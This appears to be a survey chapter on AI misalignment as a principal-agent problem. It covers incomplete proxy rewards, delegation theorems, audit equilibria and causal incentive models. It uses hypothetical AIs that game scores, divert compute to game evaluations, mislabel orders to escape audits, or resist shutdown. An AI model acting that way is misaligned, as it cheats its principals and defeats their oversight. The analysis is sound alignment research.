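*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who can tell a robot about only some of the things she values. She cares about $L$ attributes and wants more of each, but resources are limited, so the robot cannot keep increasing them all. She gives it a proxy utility function that increases with $J < L$ of the attributes and ignores the rest. The robot then keeps changing the world to maximize the proxy.

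In their example, a system recommends content to users. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7, and the system shifts attention evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement.

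| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers gain at first, and end up worse off than when they started.

If diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, the damage stops there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that true utility can fall below any level one cares to name if these conditions hold:

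- For every level of utility, the feasible states worth at least that much form a bounded region. Pushing the world far enough in any direction then makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- Some attribute that the proxy leaves out can fall far enough.

The result holds for every incomplete proxy and every way of optimising it to the limit, but it depends on the region being bounded. If the principal valued two goods equally, and the robot could always swap a unit of one for a unit of the other, optimising a proxy that included only one of them would not harm her. Regions tend to be bounded when each extra unit of an attribute matters less to her the more of it she already has.

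One remedy is for the robot to leave every unnamed attribute unchanged. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is then a gain for the principal. But in the example the system already uses all of the users' attention, so it could not improve anything without changing diversity or well-being. It is also hard to make a robot avoid side effects on many things nobody has told it about.

The other remedy is to replace the proxy regularly. At each update, the principal names the attributes that currently give her the most extra utility per unit of resources. At the start of the example these are ad revenue and engagement quality, and once all four attributes reach 5 she should stop. This works if the robot wastes nothing, moves slowly compared with her updates, and doesn't interfere with them. If the robot can be wasteful, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a trivial gain in revenue,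 and she gets the best guarantee by switching it off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combined the remedies. If the principal names the attributes that matter most and least at the margin, and the robot holds the others fixed, repeated updates lead to the best feasible state. At each step, the principal must still know how much she cares about each attribute.

A proxy can still be dangerous when it names every attribute the principal values. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider proxies that rise with each of these attributes but trade them off at different rates than she does. They look at efficient states, in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible states are bounded and some efficient state is worth only $\eta$ to her, some proxy of this kind takes her utility down to $\eta$ or below.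 In the recommender example, ad revenue of 10 and nothing else is an efficient state worth 10. A proxy that names all four attributes could therefore leave the designers worse off than the one that names two.

This proves only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues point out that estimating how likely they are would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

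A reward function can also go wrong by rewarding progress toward a goal as if it were the goal itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that mistakes the second case for the first will keep cooking vegetables instead of looking for a healthier ice cream.

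Their main example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, an instrumental state gives −1, and a terminal state, the human's real goal, gives a large reward $M$. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the instrumental state with a small probability $\epsilon$. It can then stay there or move to the terminal state, which sends it back to the common state.

Let $r$ be the true reward and $V_*$ the value function, which measures how much future reward a state promises under the best policy. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates the two to degree $\beta$ if, up to shifting and rescaling,

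$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

Suppose $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The best policy always moves on and earns an average of 0.97 per step. The instrumental state has a value of 97 relative to the common state, because the terminal state is one step away. A proxy with $\beta$ of only 0.05 therefore gives a reward of 3.9 per step for staying in the instrumental state, compared with about 1.0 for going round the cycle. An agent maximizing the proxy stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

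Theorem 1 generalises the calculation. For any fixed degree of conflation, however small, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy earns an average true reward of −1. Potential shaping avoids this problem, but here the agent collects the bonus again at every step.

Ordinary reward learning can produce this error. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and developers fit a reward function as if people were judging only what happens in the clips. But people also consider the situation at the end of each clip. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people do this, each clip is a single step, and there is enough data, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. They also cite a case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained on learned rewards stayed at the top of a ladder instead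 of going on to fetch a key.

Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever an agent can visit the best states only rarely but can linger in promising, unrewarding ones. They acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their definition of conflation exactly.

How much misalignment a principal can accept depends partly on how strongly the agent optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares a very capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy over outcomes with a policy that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. Under the paper's conditions, the agent optimises so well that it does worse than the ignorant policy unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. The main version of this theorem assumes that the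 worth of one outcome gives the agent no information about the worth of any other, which makes the designer's task look harder than it is. The paper also shows that, provided some ignorant policies do better than others, for any amount of information, however small, some proxy beats the ignorant policy when optimised to some limited degree.

### Delegating every decision

People routinely hand decisions to others whose aims differ from their own, such as financial advisers who charge fees their clients would rather not pay. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that whether this is rational depends on the agent's accuracy, its values, and its reach, meaning the options available to it.

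They begin with an agent that shares the principal's utilities but may have different beliefs. The principal *values* the agent if, for every possible decision problem, she expects to do at least as well by letting the agent choose as by choosing any option herself. She *totally trusts* it if, for any quantity $X$ and any threshold $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t] \ge t$$

The principal totally trusts the agent if, for every quantity $X$ and threshold $t$, her expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]$ is at least $t$ whenever she learns that the agent's expectation $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is at least $t$. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that she values the agent exactly when she totally trusts it.

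To meet this condition, the clinic manager would have to put the chance of a bad season at 0.8 or more on learning that the AI did. That takes much more trust in its forecasts than she needs to let it order B.

Herrmann and colleagues give an example with two states, $a$ and $b$, which the principal considers equally likely. One bet pays 1 in $a$ and −1 in $b$, and the other pays the reverse, so each has an expected value of 0 for her. The agent's beliefs depend on the true state.

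| True state | Agent's probability of $a$ | Agent's expected payoff, bet on $a$ | Agent's expected payoff, bet on $b$ | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 | bet on $a$ | 1 |
| $b$ | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | bet on $b$ | 1 |

The agent is never certain, but it always picks the winning bet, so delegating is worth 1 to the principal and choosing for herself is worth 0.

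When the agent's utilities may differ too, the requirement becomes stricter. Let $[\omega]$ be the set of states in which the agent has the same beliefs and utilities as it has in state $\omega$. Theorem 3.4 states that the principal values the agent if and only if, for all options $a$ and $b$ and every state $\omega$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(a) \mid [\omega]] > \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(b) \mid [\omega]] \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_\omega[V_\omega(a)] > \mathbb{E}_\omega[V_\omega(b)]$$

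The left side uses her utilities $u$ and her probabilities after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. The right side uses the agent's utilities $V_\omega$ and beliefs. The agent must share any strict preference she would then have. This resembles the repaired version of Worley's condition, except that each party uses its own probabilities and hers take account of what the agent thinks.

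The theorem assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, but the agent in the two-state example is not. It also assumes that the range of problems is rich enough that, for any two options, there is a third that matches one of them in some states and the other in the remaining states.

The proof depends on this richness. Suppose the agent prefers $b$, but the principal would prefer $a$ if she knew the agent's mind. We can then construct two options that match $a$ and $b$ respectively in the states where the agent has that mind, and are identical in all other states. In the states where they differ, the agent picks the option that matches $b$, which the principal likes less. She gains nothing in the other states to make up for this, so a single disagreement is enough to rule out universal delegation.

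That makes the standard strict in a way that has little to do with danger. The AI that likes blue boxes fails it just as an agent that would ruin the clinic does, although the preference for blue boxes barely harms the manager.

### A narrower remit

A principal who delegates only some decisions can tolerate more disagreement. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, she will have to accept or refuse a bet that pays $1-x$ if it rains and costs $x$ if it doesn't. She does not yet know $x$, and she puts the chance of rain at 0.5. The agent, which shares her utilities, will put it at either 0.6 or 0.4. She thinks the agent is far too cautious, because she believes it always rains when the agent says 0.6 and never when it says 0.4.

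She should let the agent decide, whatever $x$ turns out to be. If $x$ is below 0.4, the agent accepts, and so would she. If $x$ is above 0.6, both refuse. In between, the agent accepts only when it is going to rain, so at $x = 0.5$ delegation is worth 0.25 to her and choosing for herself is worth nothing. They can still disagree, because if $x$ is 0.9 and she hears the agent say 0.6, she will be sure of rain and want the bet, but the agent will refuse it.

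The disagreement doesn't matter because the principal has to commit before hearing the forecast. It would matter if someone offered the bet at $x = 0.9$ only on days when the agent forecasts 0.6. She would accept every time and win 0.1, but the agent would refuse. Universal delegation has to cover problems like this, while delegating only the ordinary rain bet does not.

Limiting the AI's options can also protect her against an agent with different values. Suppose the clinic manager thinks her AI is either a score-seeker or a helper with her utilities and a perfect forecast. The helper would order B in bad seasons and A in mild ones, which is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 to her. The score-seeker would order C, which is worth 2. Ordering A herself is worth 6, so she should delegate only if she is more than 77% confident that the AI is a helper. If she takes C off the list, the score-seeker's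 best remaining option is A. Delegating is then at least as good for her as ordering A herself, whichever type the AI is.

### What the agent can reach

An agent may also face different problems than the principal would. An AI may have options that no person has, or end up in situations that a person would not, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. Herrmann and colleagues therefore compare two probability distributions over problems, $\mu_{\text{self}}$ for the principal and $\mu_{\text{delegate}}$ for the agent.

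To keep the mathematics manageable, each problem is a gamble that the decision-maker accepts or refuses. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the expected size of the mistakes, both losing gambles accepted and winning ones refused. The gain $\mathcal{G}$ is the expected winnings from gambles accepted. The score is

$$\mathcal{S} = \mathcal{L} - \mathcal{G}$$

and lower is better. The principal should delegate if the agent's score on its own problems is no higher than her score on hers.

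In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and utilities, and each opens a box if its expected payoff is at least zero. Alice can reach three boxes, whose equally likely payoffs are (−6, 3, 9), (−8, −4, 12) and (−10, 2, 3). Bob can also reach (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 5, 5). Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57, where lower is better, so she should delegate to him. This holds even if he charges a modest fee, which is itself a small misalignment.

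The score is flawed when the two sets of problems differ. Alice and Bob both sensibly leave the box containing −10 closed and lose nothing, but the score still counts the 2 or 3 they might have won as a loss. An agent whose additional problems were all tempting gambles that it rightly refused could therefore look worse than one that never faced them. Average payoff is a safer comparison, and here it leads to the same conclusion, with 0.67 for Alice and 1.9 for Bob.

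An AI's reach can make delegation worthwhile even when its goals are completely opposed to the principal's. If the worst order an AI could place with a new wholesaler were worth 7 to the clinic manager, she would do better to let it order than to place order A herself, even if it were trying to harm her. But reach can also add options far worse than any she has. A recommender that could lower well-being without limit would have a very long reach, and an expected score would be only as reliable as the principal's estimate of what it might do with that reach.

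### Beliefs about the agent

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties are Bayesian expected utility maximisers, which they say rarely holds in practice, particularly for neural networks. They defend the assumption partly by arguing that it makes the principal's task easier. If universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment even with a transparent and rational agent, it will be no easier with an opaque one. This is a reasonable defence of their negative result, but it does not support the positive one, because a principal who delegates to a misaligned agent in expectation of a gain needs to predict what that agent will do.

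She also needs probabilities about what it wants. The manager's threshold of 77% is easy to calculate, but the framework gives her no way to determine whether she has reached it. A long run of good orders isn't enough to show that she has, since the deterred score-seeker places good orders too. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn by repeatedly delegating and observing the results, but they consider this suitable only for low-stakes or repeatable decisions.

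An agent's overconfidence or underconfidence also affects whether a principal should delegate to it. The agent in the rain bet had the principal's utilities, so that example doesn't show that underconfidence is harmless when their utilities differ. *Confidence and Organizations* (2026) uses an economic model of agents that are biased on average. In this model, delegating to such an agent is never optimal if it is extremely underconfident, but can be optimal if it is extremely overconfident. An extremely underconfident agent barely uses its private information, so the principal gains little from delegating to offset the agent's bias.

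### Limits on bad outcomes

A principal may be able to simulate an agent's behavior even without knowing what the agent wants. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes first rejecting any policy that breaks a rule too often in simulation or whose worst outcomes are too bad on average, and then comparing the expected utilities of the remaining policies.

In Duffey's example, each run lasts 20 steps, and at each step there is a 2% chance that conditions turn bad and stay bad. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 per step in good conditions and a cautious one earns 1. Both lose 2 per step in bad conditions, and the aggressive policy loses a further 10 when conditions turn bad. A run breaks the rule if its total is −40 or lower. Over 200,000 simulated runs, the average totals were nearly equal, at 8.75 for the aggressive policy and 8.87 for the cautious one. But the aggressive policy broke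 the rule in 7.8% of runs and the cautious one in 2.0%. In the worst 5% of runs, the aggressive policy lost an average of 47.4 and the cautious one 37.6.

The cautious policy breaks the rule only if conditions turn bad at the first step, while the aggressive policy breaks it if they turn bad at any of the first four steps.

This test's results all depend on the simulated scenarios, as Duffey stresses, but not on the principal's beliefs about the agent's motives. The deterred score-seeker would pass in any simulation that always included the chance of an audit. The institution also chooses the limits, and a small change can alter the verdict. With a limit of 2% on broken rules, the cautious policy would also fail, since its estimated rate was 2.04%.

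## Can good incentives replace shared utilities?

The clinic manager can protect herself from the score-seeker by taking order C off its list, or by keeping C on the list and setting the payoffs so that choosing it leaves the AI worse off. With the right payoffs, an agent with quite different aims still does best for itself by doing what the principal wants. Such payoffs are called aligned incentives, and economists have studied for half a century when a principal can arrange them.

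### What the agent knows and the principal doesn't

In the economists' principal-agent model, the principal offers a contract stating what the agent will receive in various circumstances, and the agent accepts or rejects it. Laffont and Martimort (2001) explain in *The Theory of Incentives I* that conflicting objectives matter only because the agent has information that the principal lacks. If the agent had no private information, the principal could punish it for every action except the one she wants.

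Private information comes in two kinds. With hidden action, or moral hazard, the principal can't see what the agent does, as when a car owner doesn't know whether the mechanic changed the oil. With hidden knowledge, or adverse selection, the agent knows something relevant that the principal doesn't, such as whether the oil needed changing. Laffont and Martimort add a third difficulty, nonverifiability, in which both parties know what happened but a court couldn't verify it.

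Shared objectives don't remove the problem either. In an assistance game, the AI has the same objective as the human but still has to learn what it is.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, set out the standard treatment of hidden action. The agent takes an action $a$, which costs it effort. The action and some luck together produce a payoff $x$, of which the agent receives a share $s(x)$. With $G$ for the principal's utility and $H$ for the agent's, the problem is

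$$\max_{s,\,a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[G(x - s(x))\big]$$

subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(s(x),a)\big] \ge \bar H \qquad\text{and}\qquad a \in \arg\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\big[H(s(x),a')\big]$$

The first condition, the participation constraint, is that the agent must expect at least $\bar H$, or it won't take the job. The second, the incentive constraint, is that the agent will choose whichever action is best for itself under the payment rule, because the principal sees $x$ but not $a$.

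In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. The repairman dislikes both effort and risk. If the owner could see his effort, the best arrangement would be a fixed fee of ¼ for an effort of 1. If she can't, he makes no effort for a fixed fee, so she has to base his pay on running time. The best such rule pays $(\tfrac14 + \tfrac{x}{2})^2$ when the machine runs for a time $x$. Under this rule his pay depends partly on luck, and his effort is only ½. Total welfare, counting the owner's profit in full and the repairman's utility at half weight, falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

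Holmstrom also proved that further information about the agent's action, even if imperfect, can make both parties better off, which is a reason to pay for monitoring. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees, and the loss that remains after both.

### The price of an audit

Without audits, the score-seeker gets 9 from order C and 5 from order A. Suppose the clinic audits orders with probability $p$, and the score-seeker loses 10 if it has ordered C and the clinic audits it. Order C is then worth $9 - 10p$ to the AI, which is less than the 5 it gets from A when

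$$p > \frac{9-5}{10} = 0.4$$

If the chance of an audit is 0.5, C is worth 4 and the AI orders A. If the chance is 0.3, C is worth 6 and the AI orders C. The AI's goal is a high score in both cases, so the manager gets the right order only as long as the audits continue.

Suppose each audit lowers her utility by 1 and comes too late to change the order. Auditing half the time lowers her utility by 0.5 on average, and she loses nothing on the order itself. With no audits she gets C, which is worth 4 less to her than A. Auditing 30% of the time is the worst of the three policies, because she loses an average of 0.3 to audits and still gets C.

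The threshold of 0.4 is the AI's gain from misbehaving divided by the penalty. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime this way in 1968, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. A large penalty therefore seems to be an easy substitute for audits, since a penalty of 40 would lower the threshold to 0.1.

But somebody has to carry out the audits, and that auditor responds to incentives too. If the AI always orders A, an auditor who earns rewards for catching C finds nothing and has no reason to keep looking. Once the auditor stops, the AI goes back to C. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, the only equilibrium is one in which both sides randomise:

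$$p_{\text{behave}} = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{audit}} = \frac{\text{gain from misbehaving}}{\text{penalty}}$$

Here $r_{\text{catch}}$ is the auditor's reward for a catch, $r_{\text{audit}}$ its loss from carrying out an audit, and $r_{\text{fp}}$ its loss from a false alarm. If these are 5, 1 and 0, the AI behaves 80% of the time. Raising the penalty from 10 to 40 cuts the audit rate from 0.4 to 0.1 but doesn't change the AI's behaviour. To improve the behaviour, the manager has to change the auditor's incentives. Raising the reward for a catch to 20 would make the AI behave 95% of the time.

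This equilibrium is generally unstable when both sides learn gradually, so Agarwal and colleagues used another program to adjust the rewards throughout training. They tested this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a system where one agent wrote code and another checked it. Hallucinations fell by up to 52% compared with their best baselines.

Audits also deter an agent only if it thinks they are likely enough. If the clinic audits half of all orders but the AI puts the chance at 0.3, the AI orders C. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) treats the general case, in which the principal's contract has to be incentive compatible under the agent's own model of the world. The principal starts with a finite set of models the agent might have, and offers some contracts mainly to learn which one the agent has.

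A penalty applies equally whether an agent departs from the preferred order by mistake or because it has other aims. Suppose the clinic penalises every order except A, and the helper, which expects a bad flu season, minds the penalty as much as the score-seeker does. A 0.5 chance of an audit lowers the helper's estimate of order B from 8 to 3, so it orders A. If its forecast of a 0.8 chance of a bad season was right, B was the better order, and the manager has paid for audits that prevented it.

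### Contracts with gaps

The manager could write this contract because she knew which order to forbid. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the observation that principals usually lack this knowledge. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts leave things out because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting and enforcement cost money, or no court could verify the facts. For example, a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas.

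They argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. A reward that no known learning method can use is the AI equivalent of a fact no court can verify. They therefore regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable, and think designers should look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

One lesson from economics is that weakening an incentive can improve the outcome. A school that pays teachers by test results will get more test preparation and less teaching of creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if its designers can't reliably reward considerate driving.

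When the agent's unwritten decisions matter most, the principal may do best to sell the agent the firm, because an owner-manager who keeps all the profit needs no supervision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, for example, that a system for tagging photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the size of the network or penalised for bad publicity. Google's photo software once tagged black people as gorillas, an error that would probably have counted against it on both measures. They point out that selling the firm to an AI is equivalent to giving it the true human utility function. In this limiting case, incentives don't replace shared utilities, because getting the incentives right requires sharing the utilities.

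Contracts between people work despite their gaps because laws and social norms fill them in. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and somebody puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same contract walks around it, because she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI that can consult these norms in a similar way. They don't think designers can simply write the norms into the reward, because the right action depends on details such as whether the boxes hold urgent medical supplies or the vase is sacred.

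*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls this work mostly conceptual, which is fair, and treats the designer's choice of reward as a principal-agent optimisation problem.

### Hanson and Christiano on agency failure

If AI alignment is a principal-agent problem, economists' experience with such problems might help predict how badly it could go. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson made this argument against Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems relentlessly pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or few complaints to the police, while people gradually lose control over where society is going. He also feared that training would produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, and that many might eventually fail at the same time.

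Hanson read this as a forecast of enormous agency rents and agency failures. An agency rent is what an agent earns beyond the minimum needed to hire it. For example, suppose a courier needs at least 2 to make up for the effort of careful delivery, which always succeeds, while careless delivery takes no effort and succeeds half the time. If the customer can pay only for success and can't impose fines, the courier will be careful for a payment of $w$ only if $w - 2 \ge w/2$. The customer must therefore pay at least 4, which gives the courier a rent of at least 2.

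Hanson knew of nothing in the large literature on agency that supported rents or failures on the scale Christiano described. In that literature, agency problems get worse when more is hidden, when outcomes are noisier or when agents can coordinate more easily, but not when agents are smarter. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the rents they produce are modest. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and doubted that the child would do worse with abler ones.

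Christiano replied that he didn't expect unusual rents. He thought ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and the danger would come later, when humans had to share the world with a powerful competitor. People might then be better off in absolute terms but have less influence over the future, or they might lose a conflict. Agency models measure how much an agent can extract from a job, but not what it does with the proceeds.

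Hanson's argument is also weaker than it looks against the fear that an AI will do something catastrophic that nobody foresaw. Nearly all principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett has pointed out that it is easy to write a model without this assumption. For example, a principal who rewards an AI for reducing carbon dioxide may give it an incentive to start a chemical reaction she doesn't know about, which does so but kills everyone. Economists seldom study such models because the conclusion follows so directly, and the scarcity of these models is therefore little evidence about the danger.

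The fact that agents in these models are smart is also weaker evidence than Hanson suggested, because the principals are usually just as smart. Models with a principal less rational than her agent are rare, although Hanson maintains that the existing ones don't show huge rents. Most of the theory assumes enforceable contracts. Laffont and Martimort, for example, assume a benevolent court that can impose penalties, but a court may be unable to penalize a sufficiently powerful AI. One answer is that people would stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to a contract, but they would have to notice the problem in time.

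Hanson is right that agency theory doesn't support a forecast of catastrophe. It doesn't give much evidence against one either, because the modeller has to assume answers to the disputed questions, such as what the AI can do and whether anyone can punish it.

### What prices can and cannot correct

An owner who can't write a good contract might still get some help from the market. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which each firm hands an AI agent some computing capacity $A$. The agent diverts an amount $b$ to an unauthorised task, such as gaming an evaluation, and uses the rest for production. It chooses $b$ to maximise

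$$m(X)\,\Pi(A-b) + f(b)$$

where $\Pi$ is the firm's profit and $f(b)$ is the agent's proxy score from the unauthorised task. Total diversion across all firms is $X$, and it raises the probability of a common disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. The factor $m(X)$ is the share of profits that firms can expect to keep.

Prices limit diversion in this economy. When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, so the agents have a reason to divert less. If the weight on the proxy score is small enough, they divert nothing, even though their objective is still misaligned. The profit they would forgo deters them, much as the audit deterred the score-seeker.

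The risk of disaster works in the opposite direction. It reduces the profits firms expect to keep but doesn't change the proxy score, so diverting becomes more attractive to each agent when it expects others to divert a lot. With one set of illustrative numbers, the economy has stable equilibria with 3% and 87% of capacity diverted, and an unstable one at 35%. The disaster, which destroys 99% of output in this example, has about a 14% chance of happening at the low equilibrium and a 99% chance at the high one. Pinter also asked frontier language models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a single equilibrium with fairly low diversion. This is weak evidence, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

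Price discipline works only because the agents care partly about profit. An agent that cared only about its proxy score, like the clinic's score-seeker, would divert everything at any wage. Prices also don't make investors count the risk they impose on others. In Pinter's one-sector economy, firms may install too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut would then make people better off. With two sectors, firms may instead install too little, because more AI in one sector can raise prices in the other and so improve incentives there. Checking the agents more closely doesn't always help. If every firm does it, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the gain.

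So an agent may serve its owner fairly well and still leave other people worse off. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes three axes along which alignment can fail, which are the gap between the system's objective and the true one, the difference in information, and the question of whose interests count. The clinic's patients fall under the third, because they depend on the winter order but have no part in the manager's contract. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost, and that better engineering will not settle this for them.

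### Paying an agent and training one

An employer takes a worker's dislike of hard work as given and pays enough to outweigh it, whereas an AI developer can try to remove the dislike. Korinek and Balwit think the two approaches are more alike than they seem. In their diagram, goal space contains the principal's desired goals and the goals the agent pursues, and action space contains what the principal wants done and what the agent does. Incentives are a workaround for a principal who can't change the agent's goals. Developers sometimes need workarounds too, and human principals sometimes reprogram their agents, as parents do when they bring up children.

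The equivalence holds for a fixed environment, where the manager gets order A through either frequent audits or successful reprogramming. But she has to pay for the audits every winter and for the reprogramming only once.

Economists' results assume an agent that wants the payment. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the system's parameters, making well-rewarded actions more likely, and the system never receives the reward as a worker receives a wage. Hadfield-Menell compares the process to programming, with the reward as source code and the learning algorithm as the compiler. Similarly, when Agarwal and colleagues call an agent "incentivized" to do something, they mean only that the training signal makes the behaviour more probable, not that the model reasons about rewards.

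An audit can therefore work in two ways. During training, a penalty for order C changes the AI, but the resulting AI may want what the manager wants or may only avoid getting caught. After training, the penalty changes nothing inside the AI, so it can deter the AI only if the AI expects the penalty and already prefers to avoid it. The calculation that gave 0.4 assumed both by subtracting 10 from the score.

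One can measure whether a given system responds like that. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, and proposes measuring the response instead of assuming the agent chooses its best reply. The clinic could tell its AI that the chance of an audit has risen from 0.3 to 0.5 and see whether the order changes.

The participation constraint also carries over poorly to AI. A chatbot doesn't turn down jobs, so its principal can threaten any penalty without losing the agent. If a system could resist shutdown or changes to its reward function, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that its designers might have to compensate it for giup its old objective, as a firm pays a contractor to accept new terms, and that the original reward would determine the amount of compensation.

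## What does a causal model show about an agent's incentives?

A penalty deters an agent only if the agent has no easier way to avoid it. Suppose the clinic's score-seeker also writes the summary that the clinic uses to decide whether to audit an order. It could then order C, describe the order as routine, and probably escape the audit. To foresee this, the manager has to ask which things the agent can influence and which of them affect its payoff. A causal model makes these questions precise, and she can use one without understanding the agent's internal workings. Everitt, Fox and colleagues say in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

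### Variables and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables, a function for each variable that fixes its value given the variables it depends on, and a probability distribution over background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online. This affects how many students attend, and both the format and the attendance affect test results. Suppose, leaving out background factors, that attendance $A$ is 80 in person and 50 online, and that the average test score is

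$$T = 20 + \tfrac{1}{2}A + 10\,[\text{online}]$$

where the last term is there because students can replay an online lecture. The score is then 60 in person and 55 online.

An intervention, written $do(A=80)$, replaces the function for one variable with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. If the lecturer got 80 students to attend the online lecture, the score would be 70. By contrast, observing an attendance of 80 suggests that the lecture was in person and the score is 60.

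We can also let a change act along only one route. If we keep the lecture in person but set attendance to what it would have been online, the score is 20 + 25 = 45. Statisticians call this quantity a nested counterfactual. It separates the effect of the format through attendance, a loss of 15, from the direct benefit of 10.

### Adding an agent

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a causal model that includes an agent. Arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly, and never form a loop. An arrow into a decision node marks something the agent can observe before deciding. Decision nodes have no function that determines their value until the agent adopts a policy, which it chooses to maximise the expected sum of the utility nodes. All other variables are chance nodes.

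*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) develops the theory with two examples. In the first, a university predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade. The predictor observes the student's school and gender, and gender is assumed to have no effect on the grade. The predictor's utility is the accuracy of its prediction.

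In the second, a recommender system chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because some are more appealing than others, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to suit the user's interests without manipulating the user.

A reader who commented on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gave numbers for a recommender like this. It suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. The user clicks each cat post with probability 0.5, so five cat posts earn 0.97 clicks on average. The user clicks a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading it changes their opinion of pandas, and they then click every later panda post. Five panda posts earn 2 clicks on average, so a recommender that maximizes expected clicks shows pandas.

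### Four kinds of incentive

The value of information of a variable is how much more utility the agent could expect if it observed the variable before deciding. Carey's example is a player who earns 1 for guessing how a fair coin landed and 0 otherwise. A blind guess earns 0.5 on average and a guess after looking earns 1, so the value of information is 0.5. The value of control is how much more utility the agent could expect if it could set the variable. For a player who can't see the coin, it is also 0.5, since the player could always place the coin heads up and guess heads.

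Neither idea describes what an agent will do. A chess program would gain from setting "my opponent resigns now" to true, but Carey and colleagues point out that it may be unable to. They therefore defined two further incentives that depend on what the agent can do.

There is a response incentive on a variable if changes in it affect the agent's decision under every optimal policy. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if the agent can change its utility by influencing $X$. Formally, take any optimal policy $\pi^*$. Write $V(o)$ for the total utility the agent expects from it after observing $o$, and $V_{X(d)}(o)$ for the same expectation when $X$ behaves as if the decision had been $d$. The incentive exists if each optimal policy has some possible $o$ and some alternative $d$ with

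$$V_{X(d)}(o) \;\neq\; V(o)$$

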